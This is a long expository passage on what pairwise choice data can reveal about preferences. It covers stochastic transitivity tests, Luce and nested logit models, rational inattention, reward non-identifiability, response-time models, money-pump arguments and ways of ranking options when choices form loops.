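In the snack experiment, 31 people each chose once from every pair of 17 snacks. Si checked every set of three, four or five snacks against several models. The models with no differences between people treat the group as one chooser. The next table shows how many sets violated each model's conditions.

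| Model | Sets of three | Sets of four | Sets of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chooser, equal difficulty (strong transitivity) | 41.8% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| One chooser, moderate utility | 10.7% | 32.4% | 57.7% |
| One chooser, any difficulty (weak transitivity) | 4.0% | 13.0% | 26.4% |
| Different tastes, equal difficulty for each person | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last model does best even though it allows only 4.8% of all possible sets of choice probabilities for five options. The model with any difficulty allows 11.7%, and moderate utility is much stricter than either, at about 0.5%. Si found a similar result when people judged which of two distorted images looked more like an original. About 30% of the sets of three images broke strong transitivity, but only 0.1% broke the conditions of the model with different perceptions.

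However, the snack data could hardly have failed this test for sets of three. In any mixture of orderings, the shares of people choosing A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to between 1 and 2. Each person answered each question once, so the sum is the average number of these three choices that a person made. It can exceed 2 only if more people made all three choices than made only one. Even a large crowd flipping coins would pass, since about three eighths of them would make exactly one of the choices and only an eighth would make all three. So passing shows that different tastes could explain the data, but it's poor evidence against difficulty as the explanation.

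The failures of the other models may also be partly due to the small sample. M&M's beat fruit snacks, fruit snacks beat Reese's, and Reese's beat M&M's, each by 18 votes to 13. This loop counts against all three models with one chooser, but a fair coin gives at least 18 heads in 31 flips about a quarter of the time.

Si has more direct evidence that tastes differed. Elsewhere in the experiment, the same people compared each snack with a 3 Musketeers bar ten times. Of the 31 people, 26 never changed their answer for either fruit snacks or M&M's. Nine of them always preferred fruit snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, and six had the opposite order. A Bradley–Terry gap of 0.33 between M&M's and fruit snacks describes none of these 15 people. For them, the inference fails at its first step, because the group's nearly even split doesn't come from confusion.

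Different tastes can't explain every pattern. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C only 60% of the time, so C beats A 40% of the time. The shares around the loop (A over B, B over C, C over A) add up to 2.2, but a mix of consistent rankings can't give a total above 2. Comparison difficulty can produce these figures, but only if it doesn't behave like a distance.

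The rectangles pass Si's test, since 0.85 + 0.50 + 0.33 is only 1.68. Some inmates may have consistently overestimated one shape and some the other. The gambles that Soltani and co-authors adjusted for each student are harder to explain this way. If a student is indifferent between the safer and the riskier gamble, and all comparisons are equally hard, the student should choose a third gamble over each of them equally often. Averaging over students can't turn equal shares into 95% and 78%, although imperfect adjustment might account for part of the difference.

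Shubatt and Yang's phone-plan experiment is the best evidence that difficulty affects individuals' choices. The customer's needs were the same each time, so people had no tastes of their own to express, and someone with a fixed view would never contradict themselves. The researchers assigned the problems at random, so the people who faced the hard ones were not unusually careless.

On hard problems, a nearly even split in choices probably combines people who hesitate with people who are firmly wrong. Shubatt and Yang's earlier draft, *Similarity and Comparison Complexity* (2024), reports an error rate of 5% for the easiest problems and more than 30% for the hardest. If everyone had independently made mistakes 30% of the time, they would have contradicted themselves on 42% of repeated questions, but the draft reports just over 20%. Many people must therefore have made the same mistake twice,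 perhaps because they remembered their earlier answer or always looked at the monthly fee first.

### Near-duplicates in larger menus

So far every choice has been between two options. With three or more on offer, similarity affects utilities in another way. In 1959 Luce extended the Bradley–Terry formula to menus of any size. The share of people who choose x is

e^(u_x) / Σ e^(u_y),

where the sum runs over every option on the menu, including x. A year later the economist Gérard Debreu raised an objection that became famous as the red bus and the blue bus, which Blavatskyy (2023) recounts. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a blue bus. The town then adds a red bus that is the same in every respect but colour. Drivers have no reason to switch, so the car keeps its half and the two buses get a quarter each.

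When commuters choose between the car and one bus, the shares are even and the fitted utilities are equal. With equal utilities, Luce's formula predicts that each option on the full menu gets a third of the choices. The actual shares are 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus, and fitting the formula to them puts each bus's utility ln 2 ≈ 0.69 below the car's. With ten identical buses, each would be ln 10 ≈ 2.3 below. The recovered utility of a bus changes with the number of copies, even though the commuters like buses just as much.

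Elimination by aspects gives the right shares, half for the car and a quarter for each bus, provided the colours have almost no weight. Half the time, the chooser first looks for a car, which eliminates both buses. The other half of the time, the chooser first looks for a bus, which eliminates the car and leaves an even choice between red and blue.

Economists more often use the nested logit model, which sorts the options into groups, or nests, and lets the random errors within a nest be correlated. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how different the options in a nest are. In a choice between two options from the same nest, λ plays the part of the comparison difficulty d, and for options from different nests d is 1. If the buses share a nest and each has utility b, while the car has utility 0, the car's share is

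1 / (1 + 2^λ · e^b).

When b is 0, this gives the car a third of commuters at λ = 1, as Luce's formula does, and 48% at λ = 0.1. The share approaches a half as λ approaches 0. The model also gives sensible results when the buses differ slightly. If the red bus's utility is 0.2 higher than that of both the blue bus and the car, then at λ = 0.1 commuters choose it over the blue bus 88% of the time, but over the car only 55% of the time.

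The menu shares alone don't determine λ. The car gets half whenever b = −0.69λ, so the same shares fit two nearly identical buses that are about as good as the car, two quite different buses that are each worse than the car, or anything in between. To choose between these, the analyst has to know which options are near-duplicates or see what happens when one of them is missing. Thurstone's general law has the same problem. It can describe the buses by giving their errors a correlation close to 1, but the analyst has to estimate or assume that correlation.

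Adding a clearly worse near-duplicate of an option can make people choose the original more often, rather than drawing choices away from it. Psychologists have documented this since the 1980s and call it the decoy effect. In an extreme case from Shubatt and Yang, a person can't tell how x compares with y or z, but can see that y is better than z. If the person initially thinks each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, learning that y beats z raises their estimate of y to 2/3 and leaves their estimate of x at 1/2, so they choose y even if x is the best. Nested logit and Thurstone's law can't reproduce the decoy effect, because in any model where people maximize randomly varying utilities, adding an option can never raise another option's share.

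Near-duplicates can distort a fit to pairwise choices too, if the log odds don't add up to zero around every loop. Suppose rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, each 73% of the time, and every pair comes up equally often. All three have a utility of 0. If we add a second rock identical to the first, paper usually beats two of the other options and loses to one, so its least-squares utility rises to 0.25. The utility of scissors falls to −0.25, even though neither paper nor scissors has changed.

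An analyst can correct for this by weighting the options. If each rock has a weight of one half and each comparison is weighted by the product of its two options' weights, the two rocks together have the influence of one, and all the utilities return to 0. With this correction, the number of exact copies in the data doesn't affect the fit.

The weights don't solve Debreu's problem, where the formula divides the votes wrongly, and they don't correct for comparison difficulty. Using them also requires deciding what counts as a copy. Two buses that differ only in colour are an easy case, but a trip to Paris and the same trip plus $500 share nearly all their features and may still differ greatly in value.

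## What choices alone cannot reveal

More votes on the same pair make each option's share more precise, but they don't show whether a nearly even split comes from a small difference in value or from a large one that people find hard to see. Xing makes this exact by writing the log odds of choosing A over B as

ℓ = η + β·Δ.

The value gap Δ is how much better the person would judge A to be after considering everything relevant. The attention β is how strongly that gap affects the choice. It is never negative, and it is the inverse of comparison difficulty. The default η is any pull towards A that doesn't depend on the gap, such as a habit, a familiar brand or being first on the list.

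This formula comes from the theory of rational inattention, in which learning about the options takes effort and people decide how much to make. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that the best strategy, under a standard measure of information, gives log odds of this form. There β is 1 divided by the effort needed per unit of information, and η reflects what the person expected before looking. Someone whose favourite restaurant has usually been the better choice will lean towards it before reading the other menu. Such a default contains some information about value, so removing it isn't always an improvement. Xing uses the formula more loosely, letting η also include effects of order and format.

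### One share, many explanations

Suppose A wins 73% of the time, so that the log odds are 1. All of these explanations fit equally well.

| Value gap Δ | Attention β | Default η | η + β·Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −10 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |

In the last row, B is much better than A, but people barely notice and mostly pick A out of habit. A million more answers would show very precisely that the total is 1, but all four rows would still fit. The same is true for any number of options. Xing points out that an analyst can assign any values to the options and any amount of attention to each pair, then set η = ℓ − β·Δ to reproduce every choice probability exactly.

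Averaging over both orders removes a default that comes from position, but not one that belongs to an option. Suppose the considered values of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2, attention is 1 for every pair, and familiarity adds 4 to A, 2 to B and nothing to C. Then A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time and A beats C 88% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fits these choices perfectly with utilities of 2, 1 and 0, which reverses the considered order. So a fit with no cyclic component doesn't guarantee that the utilities measure value.

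Even without defaults, the choices determine only the product β·Δ. Low attention also increases the number of answers needed to find out which option is better. Suppose A is either 2 units better than B or 2 units worse, and the analyst knows that β is 0.1. By Xing's lower bound, the analyst needs at least 81 answers to be right 95% of the time. If β is 0.01, the analyst needs at least 8,100, and if β is zero, no number is enough.

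### What an agent wants and how well it pursues it

Someone who loses every game of chess may be a weak player who wants to win or a strong player who wants to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this ambiguity is general. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and biases. They prove that every reward function fits every pattern of behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

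The theorem assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help. It also allows any planner, including absurd ones.

A natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function together, and they find three absurd pairs that do very well:

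- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the previous reward function multiplied by −1.

Each program is barely longer than a program for the behaviour alone, and no pair that fits can have a much shorter one, because its program must also generate the behaviour. Simplicity also can't be used to distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. With only a couple of extra minus signs, a program for a person who pursues some goals imperfectly becomes a program for someone who has the reverse goals, pursues them in reverse, and so behaves identically.

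Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to record which parts of the behaviour are biases and how strong each bias is. This step is weaker, because human behaviour is complicated and a sensible explanation could be long and still be among the shortest that fit. But the problem of reversed goals remains even if the conjecture is false.

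They conclude that inferring what people want requires "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable goal or a reasonable way to pursue it. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some of these assumptions.

### Assumptions that restore some information

Fairly modest assumptions can rule out most of the absurd explanations. For choices between pairs, each extra assumption recovers a little more.

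| Assumption | What exact choice probabilities then reveal |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing about values |
| No defaults | The better option in every pair that doesn't split evenly |
| No defaults, equal attention for every pair | The ratios between gaps |
| No defaults, known attention for every pair | The gaps themselves, where attention isn't zero |

Moderate utility lies between the second and third rows.

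Another approach is to change the value gap by a known amount. Suppose the log odds of choosing A over B are 0.2, with no default. If cutting A's price by $1 raises them to 0.3, then β is 0.1 per dollar and A was worth $2 more than B. If the same cut raises them to 2.2, then β is 2 per dollar and A was worth only 10 cents more. This works only if the price cut doesn't also change attention or defaults, and a bright sale sticker might draw attention to A.

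Economists call such a condition an exclusion restriction. Kristensen and Zhu (2026) show in *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* that an analyst can learn very little from the choices of a rationally inattentive person without exclusion restrictions or other known structure. With them and enough variation in the data, the analyst can recover the systematic parts of both the person's values and the cost of information, even without knowing exactly what the person believed beforehand.

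Machine-learning researchers have tried to learn the planner from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An algorithm that attributes this to short-sightedness might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, when in fact the student underestimated the work.

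They assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This alone isn't enough, because the reversed explanation still fits every task. So they add one of two assumptions, either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the person's goals in some of the tasks. They tested both on twelve simulated people moving around a grid, most of whom had a bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. The score is the reward that an ideal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred goals, as a share of the maximum.

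| How the algorithm models the person | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 67% |
| Assumes perfect planning plus random noise | 80% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known goals | 90% |
| Learns the planner, starting from a near-optimal one | 86% |
| Learns the planner with no such starting point | 3% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. The other rows show that a weak assumption can work better than a strong but wrong one. But for a simulated person with no bias or noise, the learned planner scored 87%, while an exact model scored 98%. Shah and colleagues judged that, with the neural networks of the time, this loss outweighed the benefit of learning a planner. Their methods also all assume that a person has the same biases across tasks, which may not be true of real people.

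Some ambiguity remains even if the observer knows how the person plans. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that when choices come in sequences, behaviour identifies the reward only up to a "potential", a number attached to each state. For example, if a traveller gains 10 points on entering a city and loses them on leaving, the best route doesn't change, ignoring discounting and trips that end there.

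Inferred rewards can still be useful. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Google Maps inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and improved its recommendations by 16% to 24% on a measure of route quality. Recommending routes requires only a reward function that predicts well on similar journeys, and many different functions may do that. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly notes that training language models on human comparisons can produce useful behaviour, but the learned reward isn't a measure of people's welfare without further assumptions.

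### Repeated questions and response times

Asking each person the same question repeatedly can separate hesitation from disagreement between people, but Si notes that researchers can rarely collect enough repetitions for every person and pair of options. Even with enough repetitions, researchers only measure each person's log odds more precisely, and those log odds are still a sum of η and β·Δ.

Response times add something new. In the drift-diffusion model, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, +a for A or −a for B. The evidence moves towards A at an average rate v, called the drift. If the units make the noise equal to 1, then

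log odds of A = 2·a·v,

average time = (a/v) · (share for A − share for B).

Choices alone fix only the product of caution (the decision threshold) and drift (how fast the evidence moves toward an option). *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that the model then reduces to the ordinary logistic one. Response times separate caution from drift. A careful person with a threshold of 2 and a drift of 0.25 picks A 73% of the time and takes 3.7 seconds on average. A hasty person with a threshold of 1 and a drift of 0.5 also picks A 73% of the time, but takes 0.9 seconds on average.

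Response times are especially informative when choices are nearly certain, because that is when choices alone give the least information about the size of a gap. With a threshold of 1, doubling the drift from 2 to 4 raises A's share only from 98.2% to 99.97%, a difference that takes hundreds of answers to detect, but it cuts the average response time by half. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports that adding response times made reward learning significantly more accurate on tests of image preferences.

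But the drift depends on both how far apart the options are in value and how easily the person can see the difference. A large hidden gap and a small obvious one can produce the same drift, and then the choices and response times will match. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite an argument by Drew Fudenberg and co-authors that slow, error-prone answers may reflect difficulty in telling two values apart. So a slow, even split could mean that the options are close in value or that the difference is hard to see. A fast, even split suggests that people made little effort or saw at once that the choice didn't matter.

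### A task with a measured gap

To see how much response times add, Xing used data from a task where the true gap was known, reported in *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making* (Tavares, Perona and Rangel, 2017). Twenty-five people memorized the angle of a target line, then saw two other lines and picked the one closer to the target. Each line was 0, 5, 10 or 15 degrees off, so one could be up to three 5-degree steps closer than the other. Participants earned money for correct answers, and a camera tracked their eyes.

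Xing analyzed 31,854 of these choices. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which line was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. This is almost inevitable, since the closer line was equally likely to be on the left or the right, so knowing that someone chose "left" doesn't help estimate the size of the gap. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the lines were equally close, and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest.

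One response time carries far more information about the size of the gap than the choice did, but only about 2% of what an analyst needs. Knowing the size exactly takes about 1.75 bits, given how often each gap came up in the experiment's design. Even if every repetition added as much information as the first, the analyst would need about 50 repetitions.

People also differed greatly in how strongly the gap affected their choices. Each step of difference added 0.45 to the log odds for the least sensitive person and 2.70 for the most sensitive. With a gap of one step, the first person would be right about 61% of the time and the second about 94%. Fitting Bradley–Terry to each person separately would give an estimated gap six times as large for the second person as for the first, even when the angles were the same. Attention, effort and eyesight may all contribute, and the data don't separate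 them.

All of this comes from a perceptual task, where the answer doesn't depend on anyone's values. Some evidence suggests that the mechanism is more general. *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* compared four versions of the drift-diffusion model, and the same version best fitted both moral and perceptual choices. But even if the mechanism is shared, response times may reveal less about a person's values than they do about angles.

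### Where people look

The eye-tracking data show what looks like a default. When the gap between the lines was the same, each extra second spent looking at one line rather than the other was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, compared with an average rise of 1.14 for a full step of real difference. Looking longer at a line might cause people to choose it, but they might also look longer at the line they are about to choose.

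Tavares and colleagues therefore manipulated gaze in a second experiment with 20 people. The lines disappeared once the person had looked at one of them for 0.8 seconds and the other for 0.2 seconds, and no one reported noticing the connection. People were more likely to choose the line they had looked at for longer, so gaze probably does affect choice. But that line also appeared almost half a second earlier, which may explain part of the effect.

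Treating gaze as a constant added to the log odds may be too simple. In the attentional drift-diffusion model, which *An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice* sets out, the person discounts whichever option they aren't looking at. While they look at A, the drift is proportional to

r_A − θ·r_B,

where r_A and r_B are the options' ratings and θ is between 0 and 1. Tavares and colleagues estimated θ at 0.36 for their lines. If both options have the same rating r, looking at A pushes the evidence towards A in proportion to 0.64·r. The push is twice as strong for two options rated 8 as for two rated 4, and it reverses if both ratings are negative. If this model is right, gaze data could show whether a person likes or dislikes the options overall, which choices between pairs can't.

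### Stated confidence and known answers

Researchers can also ask people how sure they are. Si lists this as one way to separate difficulty from preference, citing laboratory work by Enke and Thomas Graeber. If someone who picks A on 55% of occasions feels certain every time, their preferences probably change with the occasion. If they are unsure every time, they probably can't tell which option is better. Researchers need a more specific question to learn whether the options are nearly equal or differ in a way the person can't see, because "I'm sure these are about equally good" and "I have no idea" both express low confidence in the choice.

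People's stated confidence is useful only if it matches how often they are right. In Shubatt and Yang's phone-plan experiment, many people seem to have made the same mistake twice, and someone who repeats a mistake may feel quite certain of being right. Analysts therefore need to check stated confidence against questions that have a right answer.

Such questions can also measure attention directly, because the analyst knows Δ. Suppose someone picks the cheaper of two phone plans 73% of the time when it saves $10, and shows no default. Then β is 0.1 per dollar. If the same person chooses A over B 62% of the time in an equally hard matter of taste, the value gap is about $5. If a saving of $1 had produced the 73%, the 62% would imply a gap of about 50 cents. Pairs with a known gap of zero measure the default, since any departure from an even split must come from η.

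The weak point is the requirement that the tasks be "equally hard to judge". Enke and Shubatt could predict difficulty for gambles because a gamble's features are numbers. Si points out that snacks and images have no such natural scale, so it is hard to design a matching task with a right answer. The sixfold range in the line experiment also means that one person's β may be badly wrong for another.

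## What to infer when choices contain loops

Asking a person the same questions repeatedly sometimes leaves little doubt that their choices form a loop, which no utility function can represent. Whether an analyst should look for a utility function anyway depends on whether the loop is a mistake, and philosophers and economists have disagreed about that since the 1950s.

### The money pump

The best-known argument that loops are irrational comes from a story in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955). A department head offers Mr. S. a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). Mr. S. prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the extra prestige outweighs the $500 difference in salary. But he prefers C to A, because a $1,000 difference outweighs the difference in rank.

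Davidson and colleagues first argue that these preferences make a rational choice impossible, since whichever job Mr. S. takes, he would rather have another. They then describe how the department head could exploit him. Mr. S. prefers B to C, so he pays $25 to have B instead of C. He prefers A to B, so he pays another $25 for A. But he also prefers C to A, so the department head offers him C for a third payment of $25. If he accepted, he would have the job he started with and $75 less, and the cycle could repeat.

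A person can lose money this way even if their preferences contain no loop. Someone who flips a coin at every offer will accept three in a row one time in eight. The argument concerns people who really prefer what they get at each trade, so an analyst first needs evidence that the preferences, not just the choices, contain a loop.

Mr. S. also loses because he treats each offer as if it were the last. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) considers a person who knows all the offers in advance. Suppose they hold A and will be able to swap A for C, then C for B, and then B for A at a small price, which would leave them with A⁻ (A and slightly less money). If the price is low enough, they prefer A⁻ to B, so they would accept the last offer. Accepting the second offer would therefore lead to A⁻. They prefer C to A⁻, so they would refuse the second offer. The first offer is then a choice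 between C and A, so they take C, stop there, and pay nothing.

For a while many philosophers thought that this disposed of the money pump. Then, in 1997, Wlodek Rabinowicz found a version that works on people with foresight, which he describes in *Money Pump with Foresight*. It relies on an exploiter who persists after a refusal. Gustafsson gives a simpler one, the Upfront Money Pump. The person again holds A and knows that up to three offers are coming, and that accepting any of them ends the matter:

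1. pay a little and keep A (which amounts to taking A⁻);
2. swap A for B;
3. swap A for C.

The person would accept the third offer, because they prefer C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore get them C, and they prefer B to C, so they would accept the second. Refusing the first would then get them B, and they prefer A⁻ to B, so they pay at once. But they could have kept A without paying by refusing all three.

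This version also needs weaker assumptions about the person's reasoning. In a pump with repeated offers, they must trust themselves to choose rationally later even if they have just chosen irrationally. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020) explains that this trust is unnecessary when every rational choice would end the sequence.

### Is the loop a mistake?

Rabinowicz accepts that people with looping preferences can lose money even with foresight, but denies that this alone makes them irrational. He also rejects the argument that a loop makes rational choice impossible. In a loop of three options, one may be a reasonable choice from the full set even if it shouldn't be chosen over one of the others when only those two are available. He calls a loop benign if the full set contains a reasonable choice and vicious if it doesn't. When the loop comes from counting how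 many considerations favour each option in a pair, as in Condorcet's paradox, it is natural to regard all three options as equally worthy of choice.

Gustafsson replies that he is criticizing the structure of the preferences, not any single choice. He assumes that if preferences would force a person to violate a requirement of rationality in even one possible situation, however unlikely, then they are irrational in every situation. Tversky has to deny this, because his defence of shortcuts relies on exploiters being rare.

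Even if the money pump argument succeeds, it doesn't supply a utility function. Reversing any one of Mr. S.'s three preferences would remove the loop, leaving the order A, B, C or B, C, A or C, A, B. The argument gives him a reason to change something, but not to change one preference rather than another. It also doesn't show that he already has a consistent underlying order, so an analyst who wants to infer a "true" utility has to assume that too.

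Another reply is that the loop comes from describing the options too coarsely. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) discusses an example from John Broome. Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. But he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because he would look like a coward if he turned it down to stay home. If "home when the alternative is Rome" and "home when the alternative is mountaineering" are different options, his preferences form a consistent order, with the first at the top and the second at the bottom. On this view a utility function exists, but it covers more options than the analyst started with.

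But this can explain away any loop. If each option counts as a different one in every pair, three options become six, each appearing in only one question, and some utility function fits any set of answers. Broome concludes that people may distinguish two outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other, and Gustafsson adopts a similar rule. Maurice may reasonably care about looking like a coward, but not about which alternative was on offer. If he would still choose mountaineering over a quiet weekend at home that nobody could call cowardly, his preferences do form a loop.

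An analyst can sometimes test an explanation for a loop. In an example Mamou takes from the economist Amartya Sen, a dinner guest picks a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. But the guest picks the small apple over the big one, because the host will get whatever is left. If the guest takes the big apple when nobody will get the other apple, politeness explains the loop, and a utility function that includes politeness can describe the guest.

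Davidson and colleagues treat a job today and the same job tomorrow as different alternatives, so a change of mind doesn't count as a loop. But they also recognize that if each choice expressed only the preference of that moment, nobody could establish how a person ranks three options, because the choices happen at different times. So they treat preferences as lasting dispositions and individual choices as evidence of them.

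Some theorists accept loops. *Nontransitive Preferences in Decision Theory* (Fishburn, 1991) surveys models for people who have them, and elsewhere Fishburn writes that reasonable people sometimes hold cyclic preferences that "account for their true feelings". One of his examples is an experiment by Kenneth May, who asked 62 students in 1954 to compare three imaginary marriage partners. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off, the second intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. The first is better than the second on two of the three attributes, the second is better than the third on two, and the third is better than the first on two, so a student who always prefers the partner who is better on more attributes has a loop. If the student sees the loop and still stands by all three comparisons, there is no hidden utility function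 to find. An analyst can recover at most how strongly the student prefers each option to each of the others, which is the skew-symmetric function described earlier.

### One loop, five answers

These disagreements affect what an analyst should calculate. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and C beats A 55% of the time. Suppose also that every pair comes up equally often and that there are enough comparisons to ignore sampling error.

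A Bradley–Terry fit treats the loop as noise and ranks B first, 0.35 above A, and C last, 0.56 below A. B ranks first because it has the most wins, averaging 0.40 + 0.90 = 1.30 if each pair is compared once, against 1.05 for A and 0.65 for C. But the fit predicts that A beats B 41% of the time, not the actual 60%, and beats C 64% of the time, not the actual 45%, so it predicts the wrong majority choice in two of the three pairs.

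If the choices come from a group, B's first place makes sense. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that ranking by total wins (the Borda count) favours options that are widely acceptable against many rivals, even if another option wins the direct contest. That may be a good way to choose for a group, but the utilities then measure breadth of support. They also depend on how developers prepare the data. Many developers keep only the majority choice for each pair. In this example, each option wins one majority and loses one, so all three would then get the same utility.

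Duplicates also affect the fit, as in the earlier example with a second rock. If the data include four identical copies of B, evenly matched with one another, the fit puts A first.

The Kemeny ordering is the ranking that agrees with the largest number of choices. Here it is A, B, C, which goes against only the smallest majority in the loop, the 55% of choices that favored C over A. This ranking agrees with 60% of the choices between A and B, 90% of those between B and C, and 45% of those between A and C, or 65% overall. The order B, C, A agrees with 62%, and the Bradley–Terry order B, A, C with 58%.

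This is the right method for someone who has a fixed order and slips at the same rate e on every pair. The probability of the data under any given order is then proportional to

(1 − e)^(agreements) · e^(disagreements),

which is largest for the order with the most agreements whenever e is below one half. The example fits that assumption poorly, since the best slip rate is 35%, which would make every majority 65%. The Kemeny ordering also contains no information about the size of the gaps, and it can be fragile. With only 100 comparisons per pair, there is about a one in five chance that C's majority over A comes out larger than A's majority over B, and then A, B, C is no longer the best order. Long lists create a further problem. Ten options have 3.6 million possible orders, and no known method finds the best one quickly in every case.

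Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, also treats loops as mistakes that obscure a true order, but allows for the possibility that the choices are too contradictory to reveal it. The transitive core ranks x at least as high as y only if, for every option z,

z ≽ x implies z ≽ y, and y ≽ z implies x ≽ z.

So anything that is at least as good as x must also be at least as good as y, and x must be at least as good as anything that y is at least as good as. If we count each majority in the example as a preference, A doesn't rank above B, because C is preferred to A but not to B. The other two pairs fail in the same way, so the core ranks no pair at all. (Nishimura himself reads mixed answers to a question as indifference. Taken literally, that would make all three options equally good.)

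Nishimura lists six properties and proves that only the transitive core has all of them. One of them, prudence, forbids placing x above y if the person's choices reveal a preference for y over x. Bradley–Terry violates prudence by ranking B above A, and the Kemeny ordering violates it by ranking A above C. Another property requires the rule to keep every preference that isn't part of a loop. The others require it to ignore how the options are labelled, to reverse its ranking when the choices are reversed, and to draw compatible conclusions from larger and smaller sets of options.

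Because the core is so cautious, one odd answer can block many conclusions. In the earlier example where the worst of five options beats the best, the core ranks only three of the ten pairs, those among the middle three options. However, the core can also infer preferences that no direct choice reveals. Luce's coffee drinker can't tell cup 0 from cup 8, or cup 8 from cup 15, but can tell cup 0 from cup 15, so the core ranks cup 0 above cup 8.

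Under a mixture of orderings, the loop arises because rankings change. No mixture can reproduce the example exactly, because 0.60 + 0.90 − 0.45 = 1.05 and the triangle inequality sets a limit of 1, but one can come close. If 28 out of 60 people rank the options A, B, C, 25 rank them B, C, A and 7 rank them C, A, B, then A beats B 58% of the time, B beats C 88% and C beats A 53%. A hundred comparisons per pair would be too few to distinguish this group from the example, and it would take about 900 per pair for the violation to reach two standard errors. If this explanation is right, each ranking has a utility function but the mixture as a whole has none. Someone still has to decide how to combine the rankings, which is a voting problem.

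### The lottery that no option beats

If no single option beats all the others, a lottery may still hold its own against each of them. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, call such a lottery a von Neumann winner. It gives each option a a weight w_a, with the weights adding up to 1, so that for every option b

Σ w_a · (2P(a,b) − 1) ≥ 0.

The expression in brackets is a's margin over b, meaning its share of wins minus its share of losses. An option drawn from the lottery therefore beats b at least half the time.

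For a loop of three, the lottery weights each option in proportion to the margin between the other two. B beats C by 0.8, C beats A by 0.1 and A beats B by 0.2, so A gets a weight of 8/11, B 1/11 and C 2/11. Against B, for example, A contributes 8/11 × 0.2 and C contributes −2/11 × 0.8, which sum to zero.

Such a lottery always exists. Suppose two players each secretly name an option, and a player's score is the margin of their option over the other's. The game is the same for both players, so neither has an advantage if both play as well as possible. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, there is then a way of mixing options that never loses on average, and this mix is the lottery. If one option beats every other, the lottery always picks it.

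This weakens the argument that looping preferences leave nothing to choose. Someone who compares lotteries by their average margins, as in skew-symmetric bilinear utility, can always find one that they like at least as much as any other. The method also works without a theory of where the loop came from. Duplicate options don't affect it, as Dudík and colleagues note, so four copies of B would share B's 1/11.

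The weights are not utilities, though. If B's share against C rose from 90% to 99%, B's weight would fall from 9.1% to 7.8%. The weights can also jump. If C's share against A fell from just above 50% to just below it, A's weight would go from 80% to 100%. The guarantee holds only before the draw. If the lottery produces A, people still prefer C to it 55% of the time. This is less of a problem for a system that answers thousands of people than for someone who has to pick one job.

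| Method | Result | Where loops come from | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | B, A, C, with gaps of 0.35 and 0.56 | Equal noise around one utility function | Can contradict majorities and depends on duplicates |
| Kemeny ordering | A, B, C | Slips at the same rate on every pair | No gaps, and slow for long lists |
| Transitive core | Ranks no pair | Mistakes that hide a true order | May leave most pairs unranked |
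| Mixture of orderings | No exact fit | Rankings that change | No single order |
| Unbeaten lottery | A 8/11, B 1/11, C 2/11 | No assumption | A random choice, with weights that aren't values |

### Models that can represent a loop

An analyst who thinks a loop is real may want a model that predicts it. The simplest such model gives every pair its own choice probability. This matches the example perfectly, but a hundred options require 4,950 probabilities. Makhijani and Ugander (2018) point out in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* that such a model also gives no basis for predicting a choice between two options that nobody has compared.

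Other models describe each option with several numbers instead of one. In the Blade-Chest model, each option has one list of numbers for attack (its blade) and another for defence (its chest), and the log odds depend on how each option's blade compares with the other's chest. In Makhijani and Ugander's majority-vote model, each option has an odd number of attributes and wins if it scores higher on most of them, after some noise on each. With three attributes, this model can represent any choice probabilities among three options, including those in the example.

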